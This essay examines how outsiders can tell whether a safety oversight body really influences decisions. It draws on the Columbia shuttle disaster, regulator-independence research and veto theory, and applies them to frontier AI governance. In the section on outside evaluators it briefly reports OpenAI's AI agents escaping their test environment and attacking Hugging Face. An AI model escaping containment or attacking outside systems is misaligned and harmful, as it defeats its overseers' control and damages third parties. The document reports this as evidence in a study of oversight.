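# Observable indicators that a safety oversight body has real authority

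## What real authority is and why it is hard to see

A safety oversight body is a committee, board, regulator or reviewer whose job is to check another party's safety decisions. Nuclear operators, drug companies, airlines and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence all deal with such bodies. Some of these bodies change the decisions they review. Others practise ceremonial oversight, in which they review decisions and record the reviews without affecting the outcome. An outsider can easily mistake one for the other. NASA's safety organisation during the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia is among the best-documented cases of ceremonial oversight.

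### Columbia's last flight

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke away from the external fuel tank and made a hole in the leading edge of the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered through the hole and melted the wing from inside. All seven crew members died. The official account, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), gave the organisational causes as much weight as the foam.

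On paper, NASA had substantial safety oversight. After the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency and independence from the programmes it checked. NASA created a safety office at its headquarters that July. By 2003 its successor, the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance, set safety policy, monitored unusual events and signed the certificate declaring each shuttle ready to fly. In their first briefings to the investigators, NASA officials described a culture in which any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem.

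Safety staff at the space centres depended largely on the Shuttle Program for their funding, and the programme decided how much safety work to "buy" from them. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center in Houston held four roles spanning the centre, the programme and headquarters, so in the review before each launch he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that under this arrangement safety staff could only rubber-stamp the programme's analyses or try to win an argument in committee against people who almost always had more information and more analysts.

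The handling of the wing strike showed this in practice. Engineers saw the strike on launch film the day after lift-off, but nobody had a clear view of the damage. Over the next days they made three separate requests for pictures of the orbiter in space, which the Defense Department could try to take. On the seventh day of the flight a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, telephoned a military representative, and the military began to identify suitable equipment. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team running the flight, had not authorised the call. She asked several managers, but not the engineers analysing the strike, whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. The managers said no, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it.

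Safety officials knew about the idea. That same day Mike Card, a manager in the headquarters safety office, raised a possible imaging request with a safety manager at Johnson and with Bryan O'Connor, the agency's top safety official. The Johnson manager had heard that the strike was "in-family", NASA's term for an event within past experience. O'Connor said he would defer to shuttle management. A week later Card discussed a military offer of help with the head of space flight, who accepted it only on a low-priority, "not-to-interfere" basis, and NASA got no pictures. The accident board counted eight missed opportunities in all.

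Safety representatives sat in the meetings of the engineers, the flight's technical support room and the Mission Management Team, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described them as "present but passive". In a 28 January entry in the safety console's log, the log keeper answered a question about whether any safety staff had taken part in the decision to treat the strike as safe. The answer was that a safety engineer had been involved and agreed with the analysis. An auditor who had only that log would have found the participation and agreement that auditors look for.

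The safety staff may have stayed silent simply because they were persuaded, as many engineers and managers were. The board's evidence does not rule this out for any particular person. But the board found that the safety organisation lacked the capability and resources to examine the question independently of the programme, so its agreement added little to the programme's own opinion. The board also knew how the flight had ended and had more than 30,000 documents and 200 formal interviews to work from, advantages that an outsider looking at a safety body in an ordinary year does not have.

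### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Aghion and Tirole define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In their example, a company's shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

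In their explanation, real authority depends on information. Suppose a subordinate brings a project to a superior who has the final say. Several projects are possible, they look alike to anyone who has not studied them, and at least one would turn out very badly. Both people can put effort into finding out which is which. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she prefers, and her formal authority is real. If only the subordinate succeeds, she can still overrule him, but she would be guessing and might pick a bad one. He proposes the project that suits him best, but as long as his interests overlap somewhat with hers, it is a better bet than her own guess, so she approves it. This can happen even if she is neither lazy nor corrupt. She still has the right to refuse, but he is in effect making the decision.

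Anything that keeps a superior ignorant therefore shifts real authority to her subordinates. Aghion and Tirole discuss overload, where she has too many matters to look into any of them properly, and urgency, where the decision can't wait for her to investigate. Splitting the right to intervene among several superiors who must all agree has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole also remark that company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the finished document before getting involved usually have to accept it. Keeping the final say can also leave a superior less informed, because a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from hers may withhold information she could use to overrule him.

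The argument applies to safety review only if the reviewer, like the uninformed superior in the model, expects to do better by accepting a proposal than by doing nothing. A reviewer who fears a catastrophe may prefer to do nothing, and if no project can proceed until someone has shown it to be safe, the proposer has to inform her to get approval. Much therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. In the Columbia case, engineers had to show a "mandatory need" for images before managers would request them, but they needed the images to show that need. The accident board considered this the reverse of how an effective safety culture works.

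The economists' account also explains why real authority is hard to observe. A reviewer who has studied a proposal and agrees with it signs the same form as one who has no idea whether it is sound. Written procedures help little, because an organisation's practice can differ from them, a gap that sociologists call decoupling. Many overseers also have no right to decide anything, so "control" is too narrow a term for their authority. Real authority here therefore means effective influence over what others decide, whatever the overseer's formal powers.

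### Bodies that veto, advise or investigate

What counts as influence depends on the body's job, and some bodies hold a veto. In 2002 a task force looking at the shuttle's contracts found that NASA had no truly independent safety function that could halt a critical part of a mission, even though the safety office was already signing launch certificates. It proposed giving such a function one of three "keys" to each launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the other two. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the scheme was imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to stop launch preparations, or step in after launch if something went wrong. A veto is real when its holder can reach a judgement without relying on the party under review, and when no one overrides a refusal.

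The first of those conditions is expensive to meet. The board cited the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre that checks the readiness of US Air Force launches, as a reviewer that met it. The corporation had some 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, followed each launch from design to flight, and was not bound by anyone's schedule or budget. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches with this review, against 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. The gap could also reflect differences in the rockets and in what their owners spent on them, but it is consistent with the idea that an informed reviewer catches errors.

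Other bodies only advise. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1967, after three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test, to review NASA's safety studies and operating plans. An adviser has real authority when decision-makers act differently because of its advice, especially when that advice is unwelcome. Favourable advice is therefore hard to interpret. In 1996 the panel concluded that handing shuttle operations to a single contractor had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team reported that cost-cutting was eroding the shuttle programme's ability to manage risk.

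A body that investigates usually starts work after the decision has been made, so its real authority depends on whether other people fix the problems it finds. The US General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 1990 that safety offices at NASA's field centres drew most of their funds from the activities they oversaw, and it recommended central funding in the title of its report. NASA had still not made the change by Columbia's final flight. The board that investigated the accident ran its own tests of what foam could do to a wing panel, and it thought NASA's safety experts should have had the authority to run such tests before the accident.

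### Five indicators

An outsider can sometimes observe five things that bear on whether a body has real authority. The Columbia record contains examples of most of them.

- How often reviews stop or change a decision. The refusal rate is the share of submitted proposals that the body stops and the modification rate is the share that change in substance because of the review; both address whether the review makes any difference to what happens, as when OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra, the subject of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).
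- Recorded dissent, in minutes, minority opinions or resignations. The question is whether people inside can disagree and be heard by those who decide: Rodney Rocha, one of the Columbia engineers, wrote an e-mail calling the refusal of images "bordering on irresponsible" and never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command.
- Remediation, meaning repair of the underlying problem that a finding identified, as distinct from closing the file. It addresses whether findings have consequences, and the 13 years that NASA left its safety funding unchanged are a poor score.
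- Review time compared with complexity. The review window is the time between receiving the material and the decision, and the question is whether anyone could have understood the matter in it; the engineers' briefing on the foam strike still took 40 minutes after they had cut it to fit the schedule, and it then shrank to a three-minute item for the Mission Management Team.
- Access to raw information, which means original logs, data, documents and staff testimony. It addresses whether reviewers could check the story for themselves, since a summary can bury the main point, as the engineers' slide did when it left to the last line that the foam was, by one estimate, 640 times larger than the pieces in the test data.

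### The bodies that oversee frontier AI

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have set up their own oversight bodies, and a few outside organisations test or investigate the companies' models. The formal powers of these groups differ a good deal.

OpenAI's senior safety body is the Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI made it an independent board committee in 2024, the company wrote that the committee would, "along with the full board", oversee model launches and could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Fortune (2025) described a panel of four with authority to halt releases. The committee's position became more formal in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the change. The committee now belongs to the foundation's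 board and, according to the OpenAI Foundation, governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it, and Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined in September 2026.

This is a veto on paper, and its exact reach is not public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, interprets the agreements with the two states as letting the committee require safeguards, including a halt to a release. It adds that OpenAI has not published the contract terms that determine which decisions count as "safety and security". The report also found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help the committee's part-time members oversee the company. This is only weak evidence that no such staff exist, since the foundation could have hired them without announcing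 it. If there are none, the committee is close to the position of the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. Under the 2024 arrangements, the company's leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, is closer to the evidence. It oversees the *Preparedness Framework*, which is OpenAI's frontier safety framework. Such a framework is a published policy on which risks a developer tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. The group reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protection. Management makes the final decision, so the group can advise but not veto. These duties may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*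 (2026). Not For Private Gain pointed out that a separate policy, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, does not assign the group the same responsibilities.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides the work differently. In its 2023 account of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic described a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who can elect and remove a share of its directors that is designed to grow into a majority. The company also disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust has authority over who makes decisions but does not review models, so it could matter a great deal over several years and still have no effect in the week before a release.

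The Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of Anthropic's staff, is responsible for decisions about particular models. Under the October 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework, the officer approves training and deployment decisions based on capability and safeguard assessments, receives reports of non-compliance and notifies the board of serious cases. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In 2024 it gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. An officer in that position is unlikely to lack information, the weakness that Aghion and Tirole describe. But he is also checking work for which he is partly responsible, and the accident board objected to the same arrangement in the case of the division chief in Houston.

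The last two bodies in the group are outside ones, the UK AI Security Institute and METR. The institute is part of the British government, which founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests advanced models, often before release, and publishes some of the results. The government said from the start that the institute is not a regulator, and its early access to unreleased models depended on voluntary agreements with developers. METR is an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do and how they behave. It also works by agreement with developers. In August 2026 it published an investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR can publish what it finds, but it cannot make a developer open its records or delay a release.

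## Judging an overseer by its decisions or by its legal powers

On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release and METR cannot. Someone who judges overseers by their legal powers would start with that difference, while someone who judges them by their conduct would ask which of the two has changed what a developer did. Political scientists have tested whether regulators with strong formal protections are more independent in practice, with mixed results.

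### The case for conduct

If real authority is influence over what others decide, the most direct evidence of it is a decision that came out differently because of a review. A charter or statute is only a reason to expect such decisions. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) gives two reasons why the law can mislead. No law can specify who prevails in every situation, so tradition fills the gaps at best and power politics at worst. Even where a law is explicit, people may not follow it. NASA's safety office before the Columbia accident, for example, had less authority in practice than on paper.

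Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, make a similar argument about people who check the output of AI systems at work. They use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a human appears to supervise but has no practical capacity for independent judgement. The reviewer may lack the time, expertise or evidence to form a view, or the authority to act on it. Kasneci and Kasneci want organisations to test what reviewers can do instead of just recording that a human took part.

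Proposed measures include override quality, which presumably means how often reviewers were right when they overruled the system. Others are how often reviewers escalate a case, how many near misses they report and how long they spend on each case. Organisations could then look back at past cases to see whether reviewers had been able to change the outcome.

Another of their measures is the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch. An organisation plants mistakes in the material and counts how many the reviewer finds. This helps with a problem Kasneci and Kasneci raise, that a reviewer who approves nearly everything may be seeing good work or may not be checking it at all. Suppose a reviewer approves 98 percent of ordinary cases. If she also catches 18 of 20 planted errors, her approvals are some evidence that the work is good, but if she catches only two, they are very little evidence.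 The test is easier to run on someone who handles hundreds of cases than on a board that considers a few product launches a year. It also measures whether the reviewer notices problems, not whether anyone acts on her objections, so the look back at outcomes is needed as well.

Kasneci and Kasneci made these proposals in a perspective article and did not test them on any organisation. Others have done little such testing for AI. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies on who is accountable for the output of large language models. They found that the literature often invokes human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. They also found no shared measures of accountability, and most of the mechanisms in the studies were argued for but not measured.

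### The case for legal powers

Supporters of the legal approach can reply that an overseer's conduct is a poor guide to its authority in most years. A board that reviews four launches a year makes few decisions to judge it by, and even a refusal may be for show, since an overseer that wants to look strict can reject a proposal that hardly anyone wanted. A low number of refusals proves little either, because developers may drop proposals that they expect the overseer to reject. Evidence from conduct also tends to arrive late. Outsiders can read a statute on the day it takes effect, but a body may go for years without a serious dispute, and they then find out whether it can stop anything only when a disaster is already possible.

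Reformers can also change a statute. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, point out that the formal rules are the main thing politicians control when they hand power to a regulator. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, list four reasons to expect politicians to keep to those rules afterwards. Politicians may believe that independent regulators make better decisions, want someone else to take the blame for unpopular ones, think it improper to interfere, or fear criticism for interfering. All four could apply to a company's directors and its safety committee, although directors who can keep their interference private have less criticism to fear.

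*The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) turned legal provisions into a score between 0 and 1. Gilardi sent questionnaires to agency officials and asked only about facts written in statutes. He then scored five dimensions and averaged them equally.

| Dimension | What Gilardi scored | An answer worth 1 | An answer worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the agency | Term, appointment, dismissal, other offices, renewal, required independence | Dismissal is impossible | The appointer can dismiss the head at will |
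| Management board | The same six items | Terms of more than eight years | No fixed term |
| Relations with government and parliament | Stated independence, reporting duties, who can overturn decisions | Only a court can overturn a decision | The government can overturn decisions unconditionally |
| Finance and organisation | Source and control of the budget, internal organisation, staffing | Fees from the regulated industry fund the agency | The government funds the agency |
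| Regulatory powers | Who holds them | The agency alone | The agency only gives advice |

Intermediate answers receive partial scores. For example, a five-year term for the agency's head scores 0.60, and a rule that allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.67.

Gilardi applied the index to 106 regulators in 17 Western European countries. The average score was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83. About a fifth scored zero because a ministry regulated the sector directly. Regulators of telecommunications and electricity had about twice as much formal independence as those responsible for medicines, food safety and the environment. He argues that governments want private investors to put money into networks that cannot be moved later, and investors need some assurance that the rules will hold. Governments have less need to offer that assurance when they are protecting consumers.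 If he is right, safety regulators tend to start with weaker legal protection for reasons unrelated to the danger of what they oversee.

The index is a limited measure of safety oversight because it measures independence from politicians, so an agency gets full marks for being funded by fees from the industry it regulates. The Columbia investigators criticised much the same arrangement at NASA. The index's equal weights are also a convention. *Measuring the formal independence of regulatory agencies* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) used data on 175 agencies to check which provisions go together, and dropped four of the items, including the ones on who appoints the head and the board. It also treats the scope of an agency's powers as separate from its independence, which is useful because a fully independent agency can have almost nothing to decide.

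In the US, state agencies oversee the safety of metros and other urban railways under federal rules. The Federal Transit Administration's *49 CFR Part 659 vs 49 CFR Part 674 Comparison Chart* shows how the rules on these agencies' independence and powers changed after a 2012 law known as MAP-21. Under the old rules, an agency did not have to be financially or legally independent of the railway it oversaw, and its powers to investigate and enforce varied from state to state. The new rules require both kinds of independence, and they bar the agency from running transit services in the same area or employing anyone who also helps to administer the railway. The agency must also have the power to investigate, and to approve and enforce the railway's safety plan.

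Federal auditors now check each state agency at least once every three years, and the Federal Transit Administration's *SSO Program Triennial Audit Manual* (2026) sets out what they look for. State law must prohibit transit agencies from giving the overseer any money, which is the opposite of what earns full marks in Gilardi's index. The overseer should be able to enter property, see records and make unannounced inspections. It also needs an emergency power, such as suspending service or removing unsafe equipment. If its powers rest on a governor's executive order, the state has to obtain a legal opinion on whether they would remain in force after a change of administration. However, a governor can ask for a waiver of the independence rules, and an agency with a waiver counts as compliant.

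Most of these checks involve reading laws, budgets and organisation charts. But auditors must also decide whether the agency used its enforcement powers "when necessary", and they ask for examples and whether the action achieved its aim. This question about conduct comes with no threshold for what counts as necessary, so the answer depends on the auditors' judgement. The manual's opening pages also warn that an audit without findings does not guarantee that a state's oversight is effective. So even a system built on legal powers needs some evidence of how the overseer has used them.

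### Whether legal powers predict independence

Cukierman and two other economists studied how far governments keep their promises to leave central banks alone. Their study opens with a children's story in which Frog puts some cookies in a box so that he and Toad will stop eating them. "But we can open the box," says Toad. Governments are in a similar position because they can go back on their promise.

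Cukierman and colleagues scored central bank laws on 16 variables, covering up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. As a behavioural measure, they counted how often the governor changed, reasoning that a government that keeps replacing its governor probably doesn't tolerate much resistance. They then compared both measures with inflation, which an independent central bank should keep low. In industrial countries, stronger legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence had no visible relationship with inflation, but inflation was higher where governors changed often. They concluded that practice probably departs further from the law in developing countries than in industrial ones.

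The behavioural measure also has weaknesses. A governor who does whatever the finance minister wants may keep the job for decades, and a simple count of departures would make that bank look independent. High inflation could also be the cause of dismissals rather than their result. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) reports a later test on a larger set of countries that included the 1990s. After allowing for other influences on inflation, it found that the turnover of governors often had no significant effect, and had one only when the sample included countries with very high inflation.

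For regulators, the most direct challenge to the legal approach came from the political scientist Martino Maggetti (2007), who compared 16 Western European agencies and assessed how independent each was in practice from politicians and from the industry it regulated. His indicators included how often the agency was in contact with politicians or industry, how often people moved between them, and how much outsiders influenced the agency's budget and decisions. He used fuzzy-set analysis, a method for small samples that gives each case a degree of membership in categories such as "formally independent" and looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. Formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. The agency's age, its membership of European networks of regulators and the country's number of veto players (political actors who must all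 agree before policy can change) mattered more.

Gilardi and Maggetti plotted 16 agencies' formal independence from politicians against their independence in practice. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecommunications agency were less so. Formal independence accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in practical independence, but 16 cases are too few to settle much. The estimated slope was 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, which is compatible with no relationship and also with quite a strong one.

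Hanretty and Koop had a larger sample of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in the same part of the world. They adapted the turnover method from research on central banks and combined two measures. The first was the rate of turnover, which is one divided by the average number of years that chief executives stayed, so an average of five years gives 0.2. The second was the percentage of changes of government that were followed within six months by a change of chief executive. They treated a high figure on either measure as a sign of political control. For example, after the election of March 2004, Greece's new government replaced the whole board of the country's financial markets regulator.

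A chief executive may stay in office for years by obeying the government, so long tenure does not prove that an agency is independent. One study checked for this among the 26 chief executives who had served for 12 years or more. Eighteen of them worked at agencies where no change of government had led to a prompt replacement, and the biographies of the other eight did not suggest obedience. One of the eight was Valfrid Paulsson, who ran Sweden's environmental regulator and successfully opposed a government plan to dam a river. The evidence for the 18 is weaker than the biographies, because an obedient chief executive might well survive a change of government too.

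In Hanretty and Koop's statistical models, agencies with more formal independence had modestly more actual independence. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence raised actual independence by about 0.2, roughly a quarter of the typical spread between agencies. The country's rule of law, meaning roughly how far people and governments respect the law, had by far the largest effect. Hanretty and Koop calculated that for the Greek regulator to become as independent as its German counterpart, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator nearly the strongest legal protection in the sample.

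Their finding is also somewhat fragile. The correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03 without adjustment for other factors, so the effect appears only once the model accounts for differences between countries. A plausible reason is that countries with many veto players give their regulators less formal independence, as Gilardi had found, while regulators in those countries are more independent in practice, as Hanretty and Koop found. A simple comparison of agencies would therefore hide a real effect of the law. But the result still depends on choosing the right adjustments. It also depends on the time window, because the effect of formal independence was no longer statistically significant when Hanretty and Koop counted replacements within nine or 12 months of a change of government instead of six.

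The two studies disagree less than they seem to. A modest average effect across 87 agencies is compatible with individual agencies being stronger or weaker than their statutes, and Maggetti found some of each. Busuioc, in *Accountability, Control and Independence*, adds interview evidence that some European Union agencies had far less autonomy in practice than their legal rules gave them. A regulator's legal powers alone therefore give an outsider some information about its independence, but not enough to classify it with any confidence.

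All of this research concerns independence from politicians, which is only part of real authority, since an independent safety regulator could still be ignorant or timid. Still, the importance of the rule of law probably carries over to AI companies. For an internal safety committee, the nearest equivalent is whether the company follows its own rules when doing so is expensive, which is hard to judge from the rules alone.

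### Written commitments at AI companies

The most detailed scoring of AI companies' written rules comes from SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how these companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It gives quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores, so readers can see the basis for any score they dispute.

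The scores were low, ranging from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54 percent overall.

The gap was widest on governance, the part of a framework that covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score was 20 percent, while a company that copied its best peers would score 75 percent, so most of the missing provisions already appear in some competitor's framework. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent, and three others scored 25 percent for mentioning a similar role without much detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development and did not make clear who had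 the final decision or a veto.

Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. A company with a thorough policy that nobody follows will score well, and one with careful reviewers but a short policy will score badly. They also scored only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Anthropic's high mark for having a risk officer, for example, does not reflect the officer's own part in the work he checks.

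Frameworks have some legal force. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. But the company writes the framework and can revise it, and the threat of a fine may even encourage companies to promise less. By 2025, Stelling and colleagues had already found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Something similar happens to public regulators when politicians reverse or cut back powers they had formally given to an agency, which Rangoni (2022) calls "de-delegation" in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*.

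Anthropic made a prominent revision of this kind in February 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the company updated its Responsible Scaling Policy to roll back a commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them. The reason given in the new policy is that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

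The argument assumes that competitors would not also slow down and that a relatively careful company does more good by staying near the front than by stopping. Neither assumption is absurd, and Anthropic may have changed its mind in good faith. But competitors are likely to be continuing when a pause would hurt a company most, so a commitment that no longer applies when they continue offers little protection when the company is most tempted to ignore it. The revision also affects anyone inside Anthropic whose job is to check its decisions. Before February, a safety officer or director who wanted to stop a training run could point to a written promise. Afterwards, that person would have to persuade colleagues on the merits, and those colleagues could cite the policy's reasons for continuing.

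An assessment of written powers should therefore cover how hard they are to change and who has to agree to a change. The US transit auditors do something like this when they ask whether an agency's powers would outlast the governor who granted them. The episode also counts in favour of written commitments, because outsiders noticed the change by comparing the new published text with the old one. If Anthropic had only had an informal habit of caution, it could have dropped it without outsiders knowing.

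Six months later, one of OpenAI's written rules did have consequences. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had "critical" cyber capabilities. Its Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards at that level, and OpenAI slowed the model's development until those safeguards were in place. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading AI developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risks. The article attributes the decision to the company and mentions neither the Safety and Security Committee nor the Safety Advisory Group, so it is good evidence that the framework affected what OpenAI did but much weaker evidence that either group was involved.

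## Why a strong overseer may seldom refuse anything

A safety committee that goes five years without refusing a launch may have no influence, or so much that nobody brings it a launch it would refuse. Engineers who expect an objection can fix the product first or abandon it, leaving only approvals in the committee's records. Neither the number of refusals nor the committee's charter distinguishes these cases, so an outsider has to look at what happened before proposals reached the committee and how good the approved ones were.

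### Anticipated reactions

Friedrich (1937), in *Constitutional Government and Politics*, called this the rule of anticipated reactions. He argued that influence is hard to observe because people adjust to it in advance and so never visibly change course. In his example, Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, was asked how much public opinion affected foreign policy. Crowe could name only one case in which it had forced a change, a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked most of the influence. Officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to a move, and because they usually predicted correctly, they rarely had to reverse one.

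Friedrich reasoned that if an observer can trace even one reversed decision to a person or group, that person or group probably influences many other decisions in the same setting. By this logic, an overseer's first refusal is much more informative than its tenth, and an overseer that has never refused anything has not yet provided the observable evidence the rule needs. Friedrich offered this as a hypothesis, though, and a single reversal could be a fluke.

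Anticipating objections can also do harm. According to Friedrich, the British foreign secretary Lord Grey hesitated before the First World War to make clear that Britain might fight alongside France and Russia, because he expected the Liberal public to object and the cabinet to fall. Friedrich called this influence "of the most fatal sort". People who guess at a safety reviewer's reaction may likewise drop a sound proposal or leave an awkward test result out of the paperwork.

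### Why a dominant Congress can look idle

In the early 1980s, many scholars thought the US Congress oversaw federal agencies badly. It held few oversight hearings, gave little attention to agencies' budgets and appointments, and often knew little about their work. Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control*, compared the theory that agencies act independently of Congress with the theory that Congress controls them.

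*The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), a shorter article for general readers, explains why the usual evidence could not decide between the two theories. Hearings and investigations take a lot of effort, so a Congress in firm control would save them for agencies that got out of hand. The more agencies feared this "club behind the door", the less often Congress would need to use it. Both theories therefore predict rare hearings. This makes them observationally equivalent, so collecting more observations of the same kind does not help decide between them.

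Weingast and Moran studied the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. In the 1970s it had taken on oil companies, used-car dealers, undertakers and companies that advertised to children, and by 1979 it had a reputation as an agency out of control. The Senate held hostile hearings that year, and Congress then halted several of the commission's projects.

But the commission's overseers had changed. After the 1976 election, only two of the six members of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it had served there the year before. Weingast and Moran measured senators' support for consumer activism with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. They argue that the commission had spent a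 decade doing what the old subcommittee wanted, and that the clash came because it could not change as quickly as its overseers had.

Their statistics for 1964 to 1976 fit this account. When the subcommittee's ratings were higher, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under newer consumer laws, such as the Truth in Lending Act, and a smaller share under older laws that protected small businesses. This is evidence of influence, but the commission and the senators could both have been responding to the same public enthusiasm for consumer protection. Michael Pertschuk, who became the commission's chairman in 1977, had also been chief of staff of the parent Senate committee, so he may have shared its former members' aims without fearing their sanctions. Other economists evidently disputed the findings, since *Congress and Regulatory Agency Choice* (Weingast and Moran, 1986) is a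 reply published in the same journal as the original study.

### Vetoes as miscalculations

The political scientist Charles Cameron made a related argument about the US president's veto power, which he studied in *Veto Bargaining* (2000) and reviewed in a later essay, *The Presidential Veto*. In the simplest model, Congress makes the president a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If he vetoes the bill, existing law stays in place unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override him. A Congress that knew exactly what he would accept would put just enough concessions into the bill to win his signature. He would never veto anything, even though his power to do so had changed the bill.

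An actual veto therefore usually requires both a disagreement and some uncertainty, for example about how much the president will tolerate. But Congress sometimes sends the president a popular bill that it expects him to veto, so that voters will blame him. Managers could likewise send a safety overseer popular proposals that they expect it to refuse, if they wanted to portray it as an obstacle.

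Between 1945 and 1992 presidents issued 434 vetoes, about 2 percent of the bills Congress passed. For very important bills passed when the opposing party controlled Congress, the rate was as high as 20 percent. An overall refusal rate can therefore be much lower than the rate for the decisions that matter most. It can also overstate an overseer's power if most refusals concern minor matters. Most of Grover Cleveland's 304 vetoes in his first term, in the 1880s, concerned benefits for individual veterans, and Cameron thinks that even together they did not amount to much.

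Frequent refusals can be a sign of weakness. Gerald Ford used the veto heavily in the 1970s because he faced large opposition majorities and had few other ways to influence them. Leaving aside bills about particular individuals and vetoes that Congress had no chance to override, presidents since 1950 have vetoed about 3.5 bills per two-year Congress when one party held both the presidency and Congress, compared with just over 12 when control was divided. An overseer may therefore also refuse little because it agrees with those it oversees. If a safety committee and a company's managers both want caution, or both want speed, the committee will refuse little.

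Cameron could observe some of the veto's influence directly. When Congress passed a vetoed bill again, it had often moved the bill towards the president's position, and it often made concessions after only a veto threat. It is much harder to measure what Congress never put into a bill, because every president has had the veto and there is none without it for comparison.

### A worked example

A small model with invented numbers shows how far anticipation can distort a refusal rate. Suppose a company prepares 100 proposals, and without review 40 of them would be bad, meaning that a fully informed reviewer would stop them. Let *a* be the chance that the overseer stops a bad proposal, and assume that it never stops a good one. The company knows *a* and repairs more of its bad proposals in advance when *a* is higher. Assume that the share of bad proposals among those it submits is 0.4(1 − *a*),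 which is 40 percent if the overseer would stop no bad proposals and zero if it would stop all of them.

The share of submissions that are bad is 0.4(1 − *a*), and the overseer catches each bad one with probability *a*. It therefore refuses 0.4*a*(1 − *a*) of all submissions, and the bad ones it misses make up 0.4(1 − *a*)² of the total.

With a weak overseer (*a* = 0.1), the company repairs four of its 40 bad proposals and submits the other 36 unrepaired. On average, the overseer stops 3.6 of these and approves 32.4. With a strong overseer (*a* = 0.9), the company repairs 36 and submits four unrepaired, of which the overseer stops 3.6 on average and approves 0.4. Both overseers refuse 3.6 percent of all submissions, but the weak one approves 81 times as many bad proposals.

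This happens because a better overseer catches a larger share of a smaller number. The refusal rate peaks at 10 percent when *a* is 0.5 and is lower on either side. If an overseer improved from 0.5 to 0.9, its refusal rate would drop by nearly two-thirds, and a critic who watched only that rate might conclude that the overseer had become more lenient.

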